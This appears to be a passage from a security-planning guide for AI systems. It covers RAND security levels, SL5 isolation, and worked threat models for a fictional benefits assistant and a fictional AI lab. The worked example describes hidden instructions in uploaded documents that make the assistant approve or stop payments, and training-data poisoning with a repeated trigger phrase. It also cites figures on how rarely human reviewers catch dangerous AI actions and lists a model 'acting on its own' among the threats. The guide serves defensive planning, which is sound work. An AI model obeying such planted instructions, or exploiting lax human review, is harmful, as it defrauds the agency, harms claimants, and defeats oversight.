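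The limit on outgoing data also has to fit the system's purpose. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an answer of 500 words takes about three kilobytes. If an enclave lets out ten kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than six years to copy two terabytes. The same limit allows about 290,000 such answers a day, which might suit a research group but not a public service with millions of users. A team that has already promised its investors a public service can't easily adopt such a limit.

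Companies may also want to train one model across several data centres, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible, and list it as an open question. A company that expects to need SL5 should therefore decide how and where it will train before it chooses its sites.

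The draft's main use case is a company that is close to automating AI research. By then, its models would be worth more for research inside the company than for serving customers, so the company would lose less by isolating them than it would today. The draft also covers more than RAND's SL5, as it is meant to protect a company's research as well as its weights, and the integrity and availability of both as well as their secrecy. It is written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that US agencies use after they set an impact category. An organisation that has classified its system by harm can therefore add these measures to the safeguards it already has.

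Nobody has yet shown that a leading developer can work this way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a small prototype to find out how much extreme security would slow its work. According to its current roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), the company doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. However, it had put little effort into the matching physical security, and it has published no figure for lost productivity.

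Time may be short, since Anthropic thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its current safety goals by then, but it is aiming to complete its broadest set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The SL5 Task Force's target is a year or two after that.

Planners can keep SL5 available without building it at the start. They can choose a site with room for shielding, write security features into the contract with the chip supplier, and design the software so that few programs access the weights. These measures cost money, which is wasted if the company never needs SL5. For most systems, including the drug company's, the right decision is to rule out the top levels and record why.

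### Disputes about the top levels

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The first view is hard to reconcile with RAND's examples of severe breaches of US intelligence agencies and of Iran's nuclear programme, which had invested heavily in security. The second view may be right. Most of the top state operations that RAND's national security experts knew of never became public, so public breaches probably understate what states can do. But strong protection could be worthwhile even if a top-priority operation would always succeed, because a leading state can run far fewer of these than standard operations and would have to use one against a company at SL4.

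This reasoning fails for the most valuable models, because a state would use a top-priority operation to steal them. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what it would take to make advanced AI safe, objects for this reason to protecting the first transformative models at about SL4. The SL5 Task Force seems to agree, since it designed its standard for companies that are close to automating AI research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the same capability, but also wants a strong argument that theft would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even users backed by top-tier states. SL4 doesn't cover those states' top-priority operations, so the two requirements are difficult to satisfy together. The best argument for SL4 is that companies might reach it in time, which is a reason to start there but doesn't make it sufficient.

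The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease this conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. Limits on output were just as controversial. Supporters thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Whether a limit is acceptable probably depends partly on the product, since a research group can work under a limit that would severely impair a public service.

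Frameworks also differ in how much they prescribe. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework let each organisation set its own requirements, so two organisations can reach very different ideas of what is secure. IEC 62443 and RAND's levels are more specific, which makes comparison easier but can encourage a team to work through a list and neglect dangers that aren't on it. The EU code is a compromise, because developers must name the attackers but can choose which ones beyond a required minimum. Since the design will change, it seems best for an early threat model to fix the attacker and leave the measures open, except those that take years to prepare.

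It is also unclear whether companies can reach SL5 without government help. RAND thought in 2024 that they would probably need help from national security agencies. The clearest example is vetting. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five sensitivity levels as the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they don't know whether it is strong enough. If it isn't, companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

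The second reason for government involvement is funding. The security specialists and officials consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth in importance among possible projects. The argument for public funding, as in the drug company example, is that a company will not pay for protection that mainly benefits others. Some of the researchers work for firms that could profit from such spending, but the argument doesn't depend on their opinion.

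Government help may bring its own difficulties. RAND's analysis assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations on its soil. A company there might have to leave vetting or site inspections to one of the institutions it wants to keep out. If a concept depends on government vetting, intelligence or funding, planners should record that help in the list of assumptions, name the official who can confirm it, and state the security level the system could reach without it.

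## A worked example: a benefits assistant from one-page concept to classification

Suppose a US federal agency pays a disability benefit to two million people and takes too long to decide claims. It plans an AI assistant to clear the backlog. The agency is fictional, and every figure and rating for it is illustrative. Its one-page concept makes five points:

- *Purpose:* faster decisions on about 400,000 claims and reviews a year. The average payment is $1,000 a month.
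- *Function:* the assistant reads claimants' files and the documents they upload, then approves or stops payments.
- *Model:* an open-weight model, which the agency will fine-tune on 300,000 past cases.
- *Hosting:* the agency's own servers.
- *Tools:* read access to case files, and permission to send orders to the payment system.

The page sets no limit on payments, doesn't name the model and doesn't explain what officials will do.

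### The assumptions log

The planners turn the gaps into assumptions and find somebody who can confirm each one.

| | Assumption | What rests on it | Who can confirm it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Outsiders' text reaches the model only through uploads | The list of entry points | Head of claims | A direct feed of doctors' letters |
| A2 | The payment system accepts orders only from the assistant's server | A thief can't use a copied key elsewhere | Payments team | The payment system has no such restriction |
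| A3 | The fine-tuned weights contain details of past cases | The weights' confidentiality rating | Data scientists, once the model exists | Tests that extract almost nothing |
| A4 | Officials can open case files while the assistant is down | The availability rating of case records | Head of claims | The agency retires the old case software |
| A5 | No foreign state will make the system a priority | Planning for OC3 rather than OC4 | Threat analysts | A warning that states are targeting benefit records |
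| A6 | Few past cases are undetected frauds | Trust in the fine-tuned model | Fraud investigators | An audit of a sample |

The planners should check A3 last, because if it is wrong the weights need less protection, whereas if any of the other assumptions is wrong the system needs more. The payments team could probably check A2 in a day. A5 is the most doubtful, because a state that collects personal information about Americans would have an obvious use for two million medical and financial files.

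### Assets and data flows

| Asset | Location and holder | Harm if disclosed | Harm if altered | Harm if lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case records, with uploads | The agency's case system; the assistant reads a copy | Exposes diagnoses, incomes and bank details | A false diagnosis wins or loses a claim | Decisions take longer |
| Fine-tuned weights | Training machines, live server, backups | Somebody extracts details of past cases | The model favours certain claims | The agency restores a backup |
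| Payment authority | Payment system; the assistant holds a key | Little, if A2 is right | Money goes to the wrong people, or stops for the right ones | New claimants wait for their first payment |

The full register would also include the logs, which repeat the case records, and the system prompt, which affects every decision. Of the model weights, only what the fine-tuning adds needs to be kept secret, because the base weights are public.

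Six flows are enough for a first description:

1. Claimants upload documents to the agency's website. Strangers wrote this text, so a trust boundary lies between the uploads and the rest of the system.
2. The assistant's software sends the upload and the claimant's file to the model.
3. The model returns a decision. This also crosses a boundary.
4. The software sends an order to the payment system, the last place where ordinary software can refuse it.
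5. The software logs each step.
6. Engineers download the public model, fine-tune it on past cases and copy the result to the live server. The downloaded file crosses a boundary too.

Past cases include old uploads, so a claimant can upload text today that becomes training data in two years. Planners who diagram only the live system will miss this route.

### Actors

| Actor | Motive | Access at the start | Operational capacity |
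|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimant | A monthly payment | Uploads to one claim | Below OC1 |
| Organised fraud ring | Payments in bulk, identities to sell | Uploads under many names | OC3 |
| Claims official | Money or a grudge | Opens files and edits bank details | Insider, which RAND groups with OC3 |
| Extortionist | A ransom from the agency | Uploads to one claim | OC2 |
| Publisher of the open-weight model | Unknown | Made the file the agency will download | Not rated |

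The planners choose OC3 for the ring by comparing what the ring could steal with what it would have to spend. If it diverts 500 payments a month, each worth $1,000, it takes $3 million in six months. An OC3 operation costs at most about $1 million, so the ring could pay for one and still profit. It would lose money on an operation near the $10 million ceiling for OC4. This argument doesn't apply to a state, which may want the records whatever they cost, so the planners still depend on A5.

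### Five threats

The agency uses the retailer's risk matrix with larger sums. A loss is minor below $1 million and severe at $50 million or more. A threat that could cause deaths is also severe. "Frequent" still means at least once a year, and "rare" less than once in ten years.

| | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A fraud ring uploads medical letters with hidden instructions that make the assistant approve false claims through its payment authority, and the agency pays people who don't qualify | Frequent | Serious | High |
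| T2 | An extortionist uploads a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant use its payment authority to stop thousands of payments, and some people can't buy food or medicine | Rare | Severe | Medium |
| T3 | A claims official uses the case system to change bank details in the records, and other people's payments go to an accomplice | Occasional | Serious | Medium |
| T4 | A fraud ring bribes an engineer to copy the fine-tuned weights from a backup, extracts past claimants' details and steals their identities | Rare | Serious | Low |
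| T5 | A fraud ring uploads several hundred claims containing the same odd phrase, and the successful ones become training data that teaches the next model to approve such claims | Occasional | Serious | Medium |

For T1, the planners guess that the ring sends 200 uploads a year and that each has a 1% chance of working, which gives an average of two successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the ring reused the same hidden text, the attempts would not be independent and 87% would be too high.

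By the same calculation, keeping the yearly chance below 10% would require a model that lets no more than about one upload in 1,900 succeed. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, even the most resistant model failed about once in 200 attempts. The agency therefore can't rely on choosing a better model and has to limit what a successful upload can do. If the software lets the assistant act only on the claim it is reading, two successful uploads mean two false claims, or $24,000 a year. The impact falls to minor and the rating to medium. The same limit would stop one upload from affecting thousands of people, as it could in T2.

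T3 needs a different safeguard, because the manual check of new bank details that the Government Cyber Unit suggests for its grants service doesn't stop a dishonest member of staff. Requiring approval by two or more people would, but the unit expects that to take several months to set up, which is a good reason to plan for it now.

### The impact category

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
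|---|---|---|---|
| Case records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Fine-tuned weights | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment authority | Low | High | Moderate |
| **System** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The system is high-impact overall because the high-water mark takes the highest rating found. T2 is the reason for the high integrity rating, even though its risk rating is only medium, because an impact category does not depend on likelihood. The low confidentiality rating for payment authority depends on A2. If a thief could use a copied key from anywhere, disclosing the key would do as much harm as misusing the authority, and confidentiality would also be high.

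The planners can check their ratings against NIST's catalogue of information types, published in 2008. It is still in use: NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) lists it as a newly released dataset. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, give these provisional ratings:

| Catalogue entry | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
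|---|---|---|---|
| Income, identity and entitlement information | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Payments | Low | Moderate | Low |

The planners rated payment authority above the catalogue's entry for payments. Stine and colleagues allow for a higher rating, noting that the consequences can be life-threatening when benefit payments don't reach the right person. They also warn that payment information often includes bank account numbers, which can raise its confidentiality rating to at least moderate. The planners have already counted those details under case records.

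The low availability rating for case records is harder to defend. The catalogue's rating is moderate, so the planners need a written reason for going lower. Stine and colleagues accept that benefit decisions can usually wait a reasonable time, but they add that delays in a very large database can cause financial hardship and that its permanent loss might justify a high rating. Two million files is a large database. The planners' reason for the low rating is that the assistant reads only a copy, so officials can carry on without it. If A4 fails, that reason no longer applies and the rating should go back to moderate.

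### Taking away the power to pay

The planners now change the concept so that the assistant only drafts decisions and officials decide. The assistant loses its payment key. Draft decisions replace payment authority in the table, with the same ratings as the case records they draw on:

SC benefits assistant = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

The system is now rated moderate overall, assuming that officials would stop a harmful draft. If an attacker controlled every draft and officials approved them all, the payment system would receive the same orders as before. The integrity rating would return to high, and the overall rating would rise with it.

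There is some evidence on how carefully people review an AI system's requests, though it comes from programming. Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs software, can ask its user to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

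A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the developer website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If officials caught malicious drafts at the testers' average rate, 864 of every 1,000 would become decisions. Anthropic used these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Willison accepts that this is better than constant human approval but notes that the check still misses 11%. He worries more about instructions planted by outsiders than about accidents.

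Officials might do better than programmers. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the assistant's plans, which suggests that people take more care over larger and less frequent decisions. Whether a benefit decision gets that much care depends largely on staffing. Reviewing 400,000 decisions at ten minutes each takes about 67,000 hours, a year's work for 44 officials at 1,500 hours each. Each official would handle about 40 drafts a day. At one minute per decision, four or five officials could do the work by handling about 400 drafts a day each, but an agency that budgets for so few is in effect deciding that they will approve nearly everything.

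ETSI's standard doesn't bind a US agency, but provision 5.1.4-3 is useful here. Where human oversight is a safeguard, developers or operators must build, verify and maintain technical measures that make it reduce the risk. The benefits agency could use these:

- Officials record their own view of the main facts before they see the draft.
- Supervisors mix false drafts into the queue and measure how many each official catches.
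- The payment system waits 30 days after writing to a claimant before it stops a payment.
- The payment system refuses more than 150 stop orders a day.

The first two measures make officials more attentive, and the agency can verify the effect. The waiting period and the daily limit reduce the harm even if officials approve everything, as long as neither the assistant nor the officials can switch them off. The waiting period also gives claimants, who have the most to lose, a chance to object. A thousand false approvals would still cost $3 million over three months, which is serious rather than severe. The planners can defend a moderate integrity rating with these limits in place, but not with human review alone.

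### The same steps for an AI laboratory

A fictional laboratory plans a model that will carry out AI research with little human help. It goes through the same steps:

- *Assumption:* the model will serve only the laboratory's own researchers.
- *Main asset:* the weights, since anyone who steals them and has enough computing power gets an automated research team. Know-how comes next.
- *Flows:* papers, code and data come in, and research results go out.
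- *Actors:* state intelligence services, insiders, and perhaps the model itself.
- *Worst threat:* a state recruits an engineer who copies the weights from the training network, and the state uses them to speed up its own AI programme.
- *Impact category:* high for confidentiality and integrity and moderate for availability, so high overall.

A leading state could well make this theft a top priority, so the attacker is rated OC5 and the target is SL5, which the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to provide.

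The threat list also affects the building, so the architects need it before they draw the walls. Under the draft, the choice of US government rules for secret-intelligence rooms depends on whether the laboratory is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, models acting on their own and theft of know-how.

The incoming papers and data are a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues require the laboratory to hold outside data in an isolated area until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it. They admit that no current method reliably detects malicious content from a sophisticated attacker, so the laboratory should record this as an unresolved risk.

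The laboratory might assign its know-how about training methods the top insight security level defined by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and assign its know-how about routine tools a lower one.

### Recording both classifications

| | Assistant that pays | Assistant that drafts | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality / integrity / availability | Moderate / high / moderate | Moderate / moderate / low | High / high / moderate |
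| Overall impact | High | Moderate | High |
| Strongest likely attacker | OC3 | OC3 | OC5 |
| RAND level for the weights | SL3 | SL3 | SL5 |

The assistant that can make payments and the laboratory are both high-impact, but the assistant has to withstand a fraud ring, while the laboratory has to withstand a leading state. Removing the assistant's ability to make payments lowers its impact category but leaves its security level at SL3, because the weights still contain the same records and the fraud ring could still want them.

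An impact category covers all the system's information and, if the planners list them, its commands, whereas RAND's levels cover only the theft or copying of weights.

SL3 may be a poor fit even for the agency's weights. RAND assumed models that take up terabytes, because their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. The agency's fine-tuning might produce a 200-megabyte adapter, which fits on any memory stick. The planners should therefore worry more about who can access the file than about limits on network traffic.

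It makes sense to record both results and use each for what it covers. The impact category determines the safeguards for the whole system. The security level adds measures wherever a copy of the weights exists. If both lead to the same kind of safeguard, the designers use the stricter version. The agency should also test the payment controls against an OC3 attacker, although RAND has no security level for those controls.

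Thiergart and colleagues combine the two similarly. They expect an SL5 laboratory to need most of the safeguards in existing high-security baselines as well as their own additions. They plan to map their requirements to several of these baselines, including the one for national security systems.

A low result on one scale doesn't justify lowering the other. An official who argues that fraud rings aren't very capable may have a case for SL2, but stopped payments would still do just as much harm.

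### What reopens the threat model

Under provision 5.1.3-1.1 of ETSI's standard, threat modelling and risk management must address any security risk that arises when somebody adds or changes a setting or configuration option at any stage of the system's life. The provision doesn't mention new tools, data sources or suppliers, so a complete list of triggers must also draw on other provisions.

| Trigger | Example | What to redo | ETSI provision |
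|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The agency raises the upload limit from 20 pages to 200 | Threats from uploads | 5.1.3-1.1 |
| New tool | The assistant may email claimants | Flows, threats, impact ratings | 5.1.2-6, on permissions |
| New data source | Doctors send letters directly | A1, flows, threats | 5.1.2-6 |
| New supplier or component | A cloud company hosts the model | Asset locations, actors | 5.1.2-7 and 5.1.2-4 |
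| Major update | The agency changes the underlying model | Security tests, A3 | 5.4.1-2, a recommendation |
| Jump in attacker capability | An open-weight model completes AISI's Zero Energy test | Actors, likelihoods, security level | Only the regular reviews in 5.1.3-1, a recommendation |
| Failed assumption | The agency retires the old case software | Everything that rests on A4 | None |

A team that held a workshop for every changed setting would soon stop holding them. For most changes, an engineer can write one line confirming that the change adds no flow, permission or reader. Somebody still has to check, because even a seemingly trivial change like the higher upload limit can give an attacker ten times as much room to hide instructions.

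No provision directly covers the last two triggers, and nobody inside the project causes them, so they are easy to miss. The agency should assign a named person to follow reports on attackers' abilities, and set a date for checking each assumption.

### Who signs, and what the record contains

The project manager should not approve the classification, because a lower rating makes the project cheaper and faster. In US agencies, that job belongs to the authorising official, a senior manager who accepts on the agency's behalf the risk of running a system. Before approval, the heads of claims and payments should confirm the harm ratings, since they know what happens when payments stop, and the security team should confirm the choice of attacker.

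The people responsible for the data, whom ETSI calls data custodians, also need a say. ETSI requires them to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. At the benefits agency, this includes asking whether the agency may train the assistant on 300,000 people's medical histories at all.

The signed record should fit on one page, with the assumptions log, diagram and threat list attached. For the version that drafts decisions, it might look like this:

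| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits assistant, concept version 2. Drafts decisions and holds no payment key |
| Impact category | Moderate overall: confidentiality moderate, integrity moderate, availability low |
| Conditions | The payment system delays every stop by 30 days and refuses more than 150 a day. The agency employs at least 44 reviewing officials |
| Attacker | OC3, including insiders, as of launch in 2028 |
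| Security level | RAND SL3, for the fine-tuned weights only |
| Secrecy marking | Controlled unclassified information |
| Main threats | Hidden instructions in uploads; changed bank details; poisoned past cases |
| Weakest assumptions | A4 (officials can work without the assistant) and A5 (no state interest) |
| Unresolved | Whether the weights reveal past cases. Data scientists will test this before launch |
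| Next review | December 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |
| Confirmed by | Heads of claims, payments and security; data custodian |
| Approved by | Authorising official, with date |
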